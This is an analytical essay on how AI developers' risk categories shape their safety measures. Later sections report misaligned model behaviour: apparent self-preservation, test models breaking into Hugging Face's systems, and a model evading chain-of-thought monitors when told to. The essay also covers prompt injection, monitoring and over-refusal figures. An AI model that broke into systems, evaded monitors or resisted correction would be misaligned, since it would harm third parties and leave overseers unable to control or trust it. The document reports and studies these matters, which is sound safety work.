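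Structural risks are harms that no person or AI system intends and that build up slowly enough for people to react. Society might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI until people lose control, or everyone might come to rely on the same assistant for moral advice. Shah and colleagues leave these risks out because each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. They say better alignment techniques would still help, because regulators could then require models to meet standards that are hard to spell out exactly. The missing measures would mostly have to come from governments and other institutions, and the researchers call governance at least as important as the technical work.

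### Which came first, the areas or the measures

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the mitigations they share, so the areas should match the mitigations well whether or not the grouping influences what the company builds. A good match is therefore little evidence of such an influence.

Much of the work seems to have come before the 2025 paper. In an older hiring notice, DeepMind described an Alignment Team that studied how an AI system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes, which is almost the paper's definition of misalignment. By August 2024, the company had also published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, through which it puts its strategy against misuse into practice. But the idea of sorting risks by intent is older than the paper and may have helped shape the Alignment Team.

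The grouping could still steer later work by defining which problems are the researchers' responsibility. The best evidence for this is *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which describes the work of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah and Farquhar call the 2025 paper the best statement of the team's overall vision, and say that the paper, together with a later plan for controlling AI agents, has been "very useful for organizing our work internally". Their summary covers monitoring, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and severe risks from misuse, but has no section on mistakes or structural risks.

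These omissions are what we would expect if the chart of four areas had shaped the team's choice of subjects, but the team's remit explains them almost as well. The team works on technical ways to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and would probably have left out the same subjects without the chart. Shah and Farquhar both worked on the 2025 paper, so they are judging their own team's plans, and they are praising whole documents with detailed research agendas.

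The stated reasons for the Google DeepMind team's changes in direction include evidence and timing. Monitoring became a priority because the company might soon need it. Interpretability researchers largely dropped one technique after mostly negative results. The team began working on today's Gemini models partly because it now thinks they resemble the systems that will speed up AI research.

Some work has also applied to more than one area. The 2025 paper discusses interpretability mainly as a defence against misalignment, but interpretability researchers also helped build detectors that the company now uses against misuse. The team also investigated what looked like models trying to preserve themselves, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. The apparent misalignment was closer to a mistake, which nobody could have known before the investigation. A company that classifies a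 problem before choosing a countermeasure may therefore act too late.

Google DeepMind's team structure gives mixed evidence. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside summary, lists one team for mitigations such as banning accounts and training models to refuse, and another for loss of control. This split roughly matches the one between misuse and misalignment, but Shah and colleagues had deliberately avoided the heading "loss of control", and other teams on the list are named after techniques.

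Higher up in the company, ownership doesn't follow the risk areas. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, describes an AGI Safety Council that recommends safety measures and a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and projects. It doesn't give any single area an owner. If separate budgets or targets for misuse and misalignment affect decisions, as they did in the worked example, that must happen lower in the company.

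Changes in the wider company may matter more than how DeepMind groups risks. In 2026 Google decided to move its "AI responsibility" team to the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Team members feared losing access to Gemini developers' work and, with it, the ability to ask the right questions. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. The move was part of DeepMind's integration into the rest of Google and can be explained without reference to any list of risks.

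### Accident, misuse and structure

DeepMind's structural area comes from an older dispute over how to classify AI risks. By 2019 many people divided them into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. They argued that policymakers then think of ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, and overlook chances to intervene earlier.

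Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Regulation and legal liability might have removed that pressure, but better vision software would not have.

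Sometimes there is no failure or culprit to find. Some historians think Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped start the First World War by forcing governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

They also suggest that headings could steer mitigations by influencing whom people consult. People worried about misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, which has long experience with research that can be used for good or harm. People worried about accidents turn to machine learning engineers. Neither group has much reason to consult the social scientists and historians who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them.

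This is plausible, but the evidence consists of examples chosen to illustrate the point. The Uber case counts slightly against it, because investigators found the disabled brake and the pressure behind it without a third category of risk.

Dafoe later co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 paper, which cites the article and gives structural risks their own heading, but then sets them aside. Naming the category did not lead to measures for it, most likely for the reason given in the paper, that a developer can do little about such risks by itself.

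The Uber crash also exposes a gap in DeepMind's scheme. It fits best under mistakes, and the emergency brake is a good example of a shield, but nothing under that heading addresses why a company would switch its shield off. The crash doesn't count as structural either, because Shah and colleagues reserve that area for harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and leaving the brake on would probably have prevented this one. The definitions of misuse and misalignment use the developer's intent as the standard, which leaves no obvious place for a developer's own recklessness.

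One way to avoid the gap is to stop treating structure as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, describes it as a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or to put structural risk out of scope. An analyst would ask about incentives in every case, including why the Uber engineers wanted the brake off. Whittlestone's co-author later wrote in a comment that dividing risks this way mostly adds confusion. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

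In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wanted people to drop the division between accident and misuse. He thinks that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like climate change. In his view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He thinks the real problem is people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

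Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was wrong. Krueger granted that the point was good, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that newcomers need a simple way to tell AI that does what its makers want from AI that doesn't, because they tend to assume that all the worry is about bad people.

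In the reply most relevant to mitigation, a reader compared AI with guns. Better safety protocols can prevent accidental shootings, laws and security can prevent deliberate ones, and diplomacy can prevent wars, so the reader argued that the labels help people find the right countermeasure. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns. The comparison works for simple cases, but the Uber crash needed two kinds of countermeasure, and someone who had classified it as an "accident" could easily have considered only the first.

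Krueger's post also includes a scale from criminal law, which distinguishes harm that someone intended, harm they knew would follow, harm they knew might follow, harm they should have foreseen and harm nobody could have expected. The Uber engineers' decision would fit on this scale, but the scale is better suited to assigning blame than to choosing countermeasures, because the same brake prevents the crash whether the engineers were reckless or negligent.

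### Do lists of outcomes lead to external control?

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, argues more directly that the way companies describe risks affects which mitigations they choose. *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong* says that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, list disastrous outcomes, such as biological attacks or AI systems that copy themselves, without explaining what produces them. It argues that containment and control are the most natural response when people think in terms of outcomes, so the companies rely on monitoring, restrictions and safeguards around the model and neglect what might make the model itself behave well.

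DeepMind is an awkward example for the post's argument. Shah and colleagues deliberately avoided grouping risks by outcome, yet they still included monitoring and access control. They did so because training may fail, which would be just as true if they had grouped risks by outcome. They also put training a well-aligned model first. DeepMind fits the argument only if that training, and the human oversight it depends on, count as part of a "control stack". Almost any safety plan would confirm the post's claim if control were defined that broadly.

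The author proposes a list of causes instead. Each class must describe a property inside the AI system and point to a fix in the system's training, design or internal constraints. The classes include badly represented goals, weak respect for limits and poor understanding of cause and effect. The list excludes hostile users, confusing interfaces and failures of governance because the author regards them as things that make internal faults worse.

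Under those rules, a list of causes is bound to favour internal fixes. A list that included hostile users would lead just as naturally to vetting customers, an external control. The rules would also exclude the tool that WorkOS left within an outsider's reach, although the company's first fix was to remove public access to it. Whether a framework leads to internal or external measures depends here on which causes its author decided to allow before drawing up the list.

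A weaker version of the argument holds. Naming an outcome is little help in working out how to prevent it, because a cyberattack by a criminal and one by a misaligned agent call for partly different defences. Shah and colleagues evidently agree, since they grouped risks by intent for this reason. But the LessWrong author gives no example of a company that changed its measures after changing its list of risks. A fair test of the claim would also need a list of causes that included some outside the model.

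## Harm lists at Anthropic and content categories at MLCommons

Two published lists can be used to test whether naming harms leads companies to build filters and other controls around a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a framework of harms in April 2025. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, runs AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots with 12 categories such as hate, privacy and self-harm. Both lists are mostly about bad things that can happen to people, but Anthropic uses its list to think through the consequences of a product, while MLCommons uses its list to decide whether a chatbot's answer to a single message is acceptable.

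### Anthropic's five dimensions

Anthropic's framework covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. The company has separate rules for catastrophic risks. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic’s New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today’s Models*, the company considers seven factors for each type of harm: likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and how feasible mitigation is.

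The last factor is unusual, because risk under the ISO/IEC definition depends only on probability and severity. Suppose two harms are equally likely and equally severe, but a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) can detect one of them and nobody knows how to prevent the other. If feasibility raises a harm's priority, the company will address the first and may leave the second. This is sensible for short-term budgeting but a poor way to choose research topics. The framework itself can also let a company's existing tools influence its priorities. How much this happens at Anthropic is unclear, because the company describes the framework as a "structured lens" and not a formal grading system.

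That description comes from Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which also explains how staff use the framework, by then named the Unified Harm Framework. The Safeguards team consults it when writing the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, and when deciding how to enforce it. The framework influences testing, detection and training mostly through that policy. Testers check whether Claude's answers comply with it, classifiers look for violations while people use the product, and the team passes problems to the colleagues who train the model.

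One team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, is responsible for all of this. Anthropic names no separate owner for economic harm or any other dimension, so the incentive problem in the worked example, where each manager looked after one category, probably doesn't arise here.

The five dimensions are hard to trace any further because they largely disappear once the rules begin. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 groups of prohibitions, under headings such as weapons, fraud, children's safety and surveillance, and many of these groups cover more than one dimension. A romance scam, for example, does both economic and psychological harm. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, uses another set of headings for the risks the company looks for, including cybersecurity, discrimination, child safety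 and election integrity.

The resulting measures include many besides filters. Before the 2024 US election, outside experts helped Anthropic work out when Claude might give outdated information, and the company added a banner that sent voters to a reliable source. ThroughLine, an organization that supports people in crisis online, advised on how Claude should talk about self-harm, so that it wouldn't simply refuse or misinterpret users. Anthropic requires its customers to have a qualified person review medical, legal and credit recommendations before anyone relies on them.

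The newest rules took effect in November 2026 and cover machines that Claude controls without human approval and that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the machine itself or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose, regardless of what the model outputs. These rules protect people whether the cause is an attacker, a misaligned model or a mistake.

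### Computer use and the 45% cut in refusals

One of the two main examples Anthropic has given of the framework at work is computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer much as a person would. Tests before launch showed that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic responded with new detection methods and an option to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts. It also added protections against prompt injection, in which text planted in a place such as a web page tricks the model into doing something the user never asked for. According to Enterprise AI World, the company also used the framework to examine banking and financial software, where unauthorized automation could lead to fraud, and to identify where it might need more monitoring and enforcement.

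But when Anthropic's researchers evaluated computer use in detail, they sorted its risks by cause. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a technical report on one model, has one heading for malicious users and another for prompt injection. To counter prompt injection, the company trained the model to resist it and added classifiers that stop the model partway through a task. On 176 test tasks, the model avoided 74% of attacks without these measures and 88% with them, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

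A list of harms would not have separated the two problems, since a stolen password harms its owner equally whether a hostile user or a hostile web page caused the theft. The framework may have helped staff see that fraud and spam deserved attention, but to design defences they also had to know who the attacker was. Google DeepMind's researchers grouped risks by intent for much the same reason.

In Anthropic's other example, earlier Claude models were too cautious and refused some harmless requests because they sounded dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor in its standard mode, and 31% fewer when it reasoned at length before answering. To train it, Anthropic generated several answers to each of a range of prompts and scored them with classifiers for refusals, policy violations and helpfulness. Training favoured the answer that broke the company's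 policies least, or the more helpful one if none broke them. Anthropic thus used a detector of harmful text, the main component of a filter, to change the model itself.

The results on one set of test prompts, which Anthropic had collected separately from its training prompts, give a fuller picture than the headline figure:

| Claude's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
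| Helpful, within policy | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% |

For every 1,000 prompts, the new model made about 103 fewer unnecessary refusals and committed about 4 more policy violations. Anthropic calls the violation rate low, which is fair, but it tripled. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on what the extra violations were, because four rude jokes would matter far less than four recipes for nerve gas. A count of violations doesn't measure their severity, so a framework that makes staff consider the scale and duration of harm could help with that judgement.

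Neither example is good evidence that the framework came before the measures. Anthropic published the framework after launching computer use in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Staff may have been using a draft, but Anthropic explains the drop in refusals without mentioning the five dimensions. The company also had a business reason to reduce refusals, since people don't like paying for a model that refuses harmless requests.

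### From a category to a blocked answer

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 12 "hazard categories". Five cover crime and weapons: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven are suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as medicine or law. An open working group of researchers and engineers chose the categories by consensus.

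Most of these names describe a harm or a crime, but the test classifies text. An answer that reveals a stranger's home address belongs under "privacy" even if nobody ever reads it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* uses the term "content hazards" for dangers that arise directly from what a response contains. AILuminate is therefore better described as a content list than as a harm list like Anthropic's, whose five dimensions sort consequences.

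MLCommons tests a chatbot by feeding it prompts and recording its answers. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the test is based on a document that sets out the types of user who might write dangerous prompts, the categories, and the rules for deciding whether an answer is "violating". A group of specialized models applies those rules, and people check a small share of the answers. The chatbot then receives a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each category.

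A filter can use the same kind of categories. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, is a well-known example. This is roughly how a company gets from a category to a blocked answer:

1. Specialists define the category. "Suicide and self-harm" might include instructions and encouragement but exclude crisis support.
2. People, often with help from other models, label thousands of prompts and answers according to the definition.
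3. Developers train a classifier on those examples until it predicts the labels well on text it has not seen before.
4. When the chatbot produces a new answer, the classifier gives it a score, say 0.93 for self-harm.
5. The company has set a threshold, say 0.8, and its software blocks any answer that scores higher.

Each step depends on the one before it, so a vague definition leads to inconsistent labels and a classifier that copies the inconsistency. The threshold is a separate choice, because lowering it blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

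Meta's Llama Guard filter existed before the MLCommons list of content categories. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that an early version of the MLCommons benchmark judged answers with Llama Guard, which MLCommons had adapted to its own categories. Meta later trained Llama Guard 3 on categories based on the MLCommons list. A shared list makes filters easier to build and compare, but Meta was already building them without it.

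The benchmark has grown mainly by adding languages. Version 1.1 covers French as well as English. In late 2025 MLCommons was still testing chatbots on single exchanges in the same twelve categories, and was developing attacks in Chinese and Hindi.

### An agent deletes the wrong folder

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of company accounts because the folder's name made it look temporary. The request is harmless, and engineers type the same command every day. None of the 12 labels fits the request or the command, so a filter trained on those labels is unlikely to give either a high score. The command was a mistake only because of what was in the folder, and the filter's input doesn't include the folder's contents.

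A thirteenth label for "destructive commands" would help a little, but the same command is right for a temporary folder and wrong for the accounts, so the filter would have to let both through or block routine work. It would be better to keep backups, limit which folders the agent can open, or have a second system compare the command with the user's request and the folder's contents. That second system would still be a kind of filter, but it would assess each command in context and need different training examples.

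AILuminate would miss the problem too. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the benchmark mainly measures how chatbots respond to malicious or vulnerable users, and the person with the full disk is neither. A system could earn the top grade and still delete the accounts. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the results apply only to the listed categories and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

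Content filters can catch some mistakes. If an agent is about to publish customers' addresses by accident, a filter trained to recognize personal details may stop it, because the details look the same whatever the agent intended. The screenshots that coding agents leaked would have been harder to catch, because the private information was in images, which a text filter can't read.

Anthropic's list covers the deleted folder as an economic harm, but it isn't clear that any of the policy's rules would prevent the loss. The prohibitions are mostly about what users intend to do. The requirements for high-risk uses apply to certain recommendations about people and to physical actions that could cause injury, and deleting files is neither. Anthropic makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the policy, so in practice keeping backups would be up to the customer.

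### Whether the harm or the text matters more

Developers can respond to a harm list with mitigations other than a filter like Llama Guard. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the AILuminate test works both on a model by itself and on a system with filters around it. A developer with a poor grade for hate could train the model to refuse, add a filter or do both.

Anthropic has used a content category in this way. When it tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for child safety, the model was more willing than its predecessors to answer ambiguous questions about children. The testers told the training team, which produced later versions to correct the problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that such tests inform: whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training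 should focus on.

Filters can also come from lists of causes. Prompt injection is a method of attack and not a harm, yet Anthropic built classifiers to detect it, because the attack arrives as something the model reads. Sorting some of the examples by both features makes the pattern clearer:

| | Recognizable in a single text | Recognizable only in context |
|---|---|---|
| **Category names a harm** | Encouraging self-harm: filter, refusal training | Injury by a machine: stop button, independent speed limits |
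| **Category names a cause** | Prompt injection: classifier that halts the agent, training | Agent misjudges a task: backups, limited permissions |

Filters appear in the left-hand column in both rows. A filter needs a category that someone can recognize in the material being filtered, and whether that category names a harm or a cause matters much less. Four hand-picked examples can't establish how strong the pattern is across the industry. But prompt injection shows that filters don't come only from harm lists, and the machine rules show that harm lists can also lead to other mitigations.

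The same harm can also call for different measures depending on how much material a company examines at once. Each post in a propaganda campaign may look innocent, so a filter that reads one post at a time can miss the whole campaign. Anthropic condenses many interactions into summaries and looks for suspicious patterns across an account, which it can then suspend. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 the company extended detection of misuse spread across many requests to business customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. The data stays in the customer's own cloud.

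Anthropic also checks for misuse at the level of the conversation, which sits between the single message and the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each of its responses, whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. With the model Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It has also found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

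Those error rates help explain why the system sends conversations to reviewers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the system would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 of the harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy thousands of innocent users, whereas ranking the flags by urgency lets reviewers start with the worst. The choice between blocking and reviewing depends on the system's accuracy and the rarity of the harm, and would be the same however the risks were organized.

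MLCommons' decision to classify single texts also seems to have been practical. MLCommons says it limits the benchmark to content hazards because the benchmark covers only one prompt and one response at a time. It leaves out bias for the same reason. An answer can look fair until it is compared with the answer someone else received, so Anthropic tests for discrimination with four versions of a prompt that differ in, for example, the religion mentioned. The available test therefore determined which categories MLCommons listed, as a sceptic about the influence of frameworks would expect.

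The list could still influence what developers do next. Ghosh and colleagues say one of the benchmark's main aims is to guide the development of safety measures, and they suggest that developers use the grades for each category to decide where to spend resources. If hate gets a public grade and deleted files do not, a company has a reason to work on reducing hateful content first. The categories could plausibly affect budgets this way, but the paper gives no example of a developer that changed its spending because of a grade.

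Anthropic's recent regrouping of some of its rules comes closer to a direct test. Its ban on running fake accounts and fabricated news sites used to be spread across the policy's sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts these rules in one section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. The new heading describes a method more than a harm, which might lead engineers to look for networks of fake accounts regardless of what they promote. But Anthropic had already banned the activity, and it rewrote the rules after finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude in this way. If Anthropic now builds a better detector for such networks, the misuse it had already seen would explain the decision at least as well as the new heading.

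## Dangerous-capability frameworks and different responses to the same cyber hazard

Most leading AI companies use hazard-centred frameworks for catastrophic risks. Their main categories are dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

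Dangerous-capability frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A company chooses a domain, such as cyberattacks, and works out how a model could lead to severe harm there. It then describes the level of ability at which the danger would rise sharply, tests each new model, and requires particular safeguards for any model that reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for each domain. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out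 a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

The tests are meant to find the most that a model can do. OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools and treats the result as a minimum. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. One group therefore looks at every category, unlike the managers in the worked example. But the safeguards still depend on which category a model falls into. At the High level they are:

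| Category | Against misuse | Against misalignment | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before external release | None listed | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Before external release | Before large-scale internal use | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | None listed | None listed | Yes |

The gaps in the third column are odd, because a misaligned model could also do harm with biology, and OpenAI's stated worries about self-improvement include losing human control of AI. One of the framework's "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting binding thresholds, could fill these gaps. The category covers the ability to act for long periods without human direction, and OpenAI's "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any domain. A company that read only the main table could miss this.

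It is also unclear how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, approves of the kinds of measures OpenAI suggests against misuse but objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough.

### What the companies added and dropped

OpenAI's 2025 revision gave self-improvement its own category and dropped persuasion. To qualify for a threshold, a capability must now create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring the risk to be measurable lets the available tests determine the categories, as they did at MLCommons. For example, nuclear capability became a research category partly because nobody can study it fully without classified information.

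OpenAI kept most of the measures through these changes. It still trains its models not to help with nuclear weapons, bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns. Persuasion no longer has a threshold that could delay a release. The same revision gave safety drills lower priority, but OpenAI says it preferred continuous attack testing, a reason unrelated to the categories.

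Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company had expanded its risk domains to include harmful manipulation. If DeepMind withholds a model because of manipulation and OpenAI releases a similar one, that would be good evidence that risk categories affect mitigations.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it adds a second type of threshold, raises a security standard and merges the misalignment category with the one for machine learning research. The merger puts a cause and a hazard under one heading, which makes some sense, since a model that does AI research would have good opportunities to sabotage it. The higher security standard changes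 a mitigation, but it appeared in the same document as the new categories, so we can't tell from the dates whether one led to the other.

Anthropic changed the structure of its framework the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and tied sets of safeguards to thresholds. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), mostly covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the reports but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

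Thresholds do not seem to have driven Anthropic's safety work, because that work increased after the rewrite. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in April that took priority over other work, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic says it did this because its new models are valuable to attackers and its own use of AI agents is growing.

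Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework takes what Meta calls an "outcomes-led" approach. It starts with catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and works backwards to scenarios that could produce them. One such outcome is the automated takeover of a large company's well-protected network. If a model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios, Meta stops development, and if it would only help significantly, Meta doesn't release it. In practice this is close to OpenAI's approach, since both companies test for dangerous abilities and limit release or development if they find them. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its five criteria. The more important difference may be that Meta's framework leaves out misalignment, which doesn't fit either area well.

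The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, classifies risks by both type and source. The types include risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The sources include capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and circumstances such as the tools a model can use and how a company releases it. A developer that follows the code therefore has to assess both whether a model can break into a network and whether it is inclined to do so.

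OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU code and a Californian law. It partly overlaps with the first. Under the code, OpenAI has to assess manipulation risks again, a year or less after it removed persuasion from its own thresholds, so the law made the company consider the category regardless of its own view.

### One hazard, three responses

Responses to cyberattack capability differ even when the hazard is roughly the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical cyber rating, in September 2026. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses more advanced security work, including writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. A group of testers gets the fuller capability first, and OpenAI plans to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

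Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

The Chinese company Moonshot weakened the capability itself by removing cyberattack material from its model's training, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills". The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

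| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Can people download the weights? | No | No | Yes |
| Main response | Refusals, monitoring and limited access | Safeguards on one version, limited access to the other | Less cyberattack material in training |
| Who gets the full remaining capability? | Approved testers, then defenders | Approved organizations | Anyone with the hardware |

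The obvious explanation for Moonshot's choice is that it releases its models' weights. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer can't make them keep a filter, check who they are or withdraw the model. Users can also train the model further to undo its refusals. Removing knowledge is one of the few measures that stay with the model, although further training can restore some of that knowledge. Releasing the weights would be enough to explain why Moonshot didn't rely on vetting customers, regardless of any list of risks.

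That explains only half the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have removed training data too. OpenAI's framework mentions this as a possible safeguard, but says that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability. Both companies want defenders to have strong cyber models, and both have a business reason to keep a skill customers will pay for. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its access limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

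The frameworks explain less of what the companies built. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold that would trigger required safeguards, while OpenAI had two cyber thresholds. Yet both companies ended up with a guarded general product and a less guarded one for approved users. Before its product existed, Anthropic wrote in the 2025 policy that it would consider giving different users different levels of access, but no rule required it to do this.

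Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and the hazard isn't exactly the same for all three, since they report results on different tests. A comparison within one company that released both an open model and a closed model with similar cyber skills would be more informative. If the company's mitigations differed between the two models while its list of risks stayed the same, the form of release would be the likely reason.

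### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence so far that crossing a threshold can lead to new safety measures. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

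OpenAI was also dealing with a serious incident, which makes it harder to tell what caused each measure. Other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, gives both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but some of the measures can be traced to one or the other. The two-week pause in training came after the breach. OpenAI already monitored training and tests in which its strongest models used tools, and it extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools "once we determined" that the model might be Critical.

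That extension was expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running whatever it monitors. If OpenAI had let cost override its categories, it would probably have looked for something cheaper, although the recent breach must have made the expense easier to justify.

The rating also led OpenAI to consider causes, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) divides into misuse and misalignment. To counter misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is large but not sufficient by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also runs classifiers, applies a stricter refusal policy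 to accounts it considers risky, and limits access.

OpenAI addressed misalignment by changing the model's training and adding monitors that can stop a task. It built a test from the hardest problems in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The monitors depend partly on that reasoning, so they may be least effective on the models that most need monitoring.

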